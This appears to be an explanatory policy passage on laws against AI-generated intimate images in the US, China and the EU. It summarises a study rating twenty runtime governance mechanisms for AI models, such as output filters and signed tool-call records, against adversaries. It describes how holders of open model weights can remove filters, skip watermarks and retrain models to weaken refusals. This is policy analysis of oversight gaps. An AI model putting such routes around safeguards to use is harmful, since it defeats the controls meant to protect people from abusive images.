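The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Hash matching can help find the copies. But the victim has to discover the image first, and other people may have seen it by then. The act doesn't require an image generator to check its output.

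China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label.

A company that runs an image generator and a social network in all three places would therefore need at least a safeguard at the point of generation for the EU, a removal process for the US, and two kinds of label for China. Meeting one duty does little to satisfy the others, because a labelled image can still be illegal, and removing an image quickly doesn't stop the generator from making another.

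### Models run without the provider's checks

The EU's safeguards and China's labels work only if whoever runs the model keeps them switched on. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them, including output filters, permission checks on tool calls and signed records of those calls. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology in a product. The evidence comes mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

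A safeguard with a commercial basis may still be incomplete. For example, some providers sign tool calls, but outsiders can't use the signatures to verify where a call came from. Proof that a model ran in a protected environment is not among the fifteen, because none of the four providers offers it through its model interface. The count also depends on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously. Both are among the fifteen, so using that rater's scores would reduce the count to thirteen.

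The figure of fifteen also assumes a *cooperative deployer*, one that applies the filters it claims to apply and reports honestly. Ansari rated each mechanism again against people trying to defeat it:

| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| Deployer with a state's resources | 0 |

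When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloads them can become the deployer. That person can delete the output filter, skip the watermark, keep no decision records, and retrain the model to weaken its refusals. Ansari notes that a model on a private computer has no shared monitoring, and suggests controls on the hardware as a fallback.

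Checks outside the model still work. A social network can examine a picture when someone uploads it, and a payment company can enforce a refund limit whichever model wrote the request. An honest business can run a guard model next to an open model on its own computers. These measures don't help when someone makes a sexual image of a classmate at home and sends it directly to her friends.

The EU's bans can apply to openly released systems, although what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the provider released the system. Removing sexual images from the training data builds a safeguard into the weights, whereas a user may be able to remove a separate filter just by editing the code. Much could depend on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. Deleting one line of code hardly seems significant, but retraining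 the model on thousands of new images might be. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a person making images at home would fall outside the ban on use, though criminal law may still apply.
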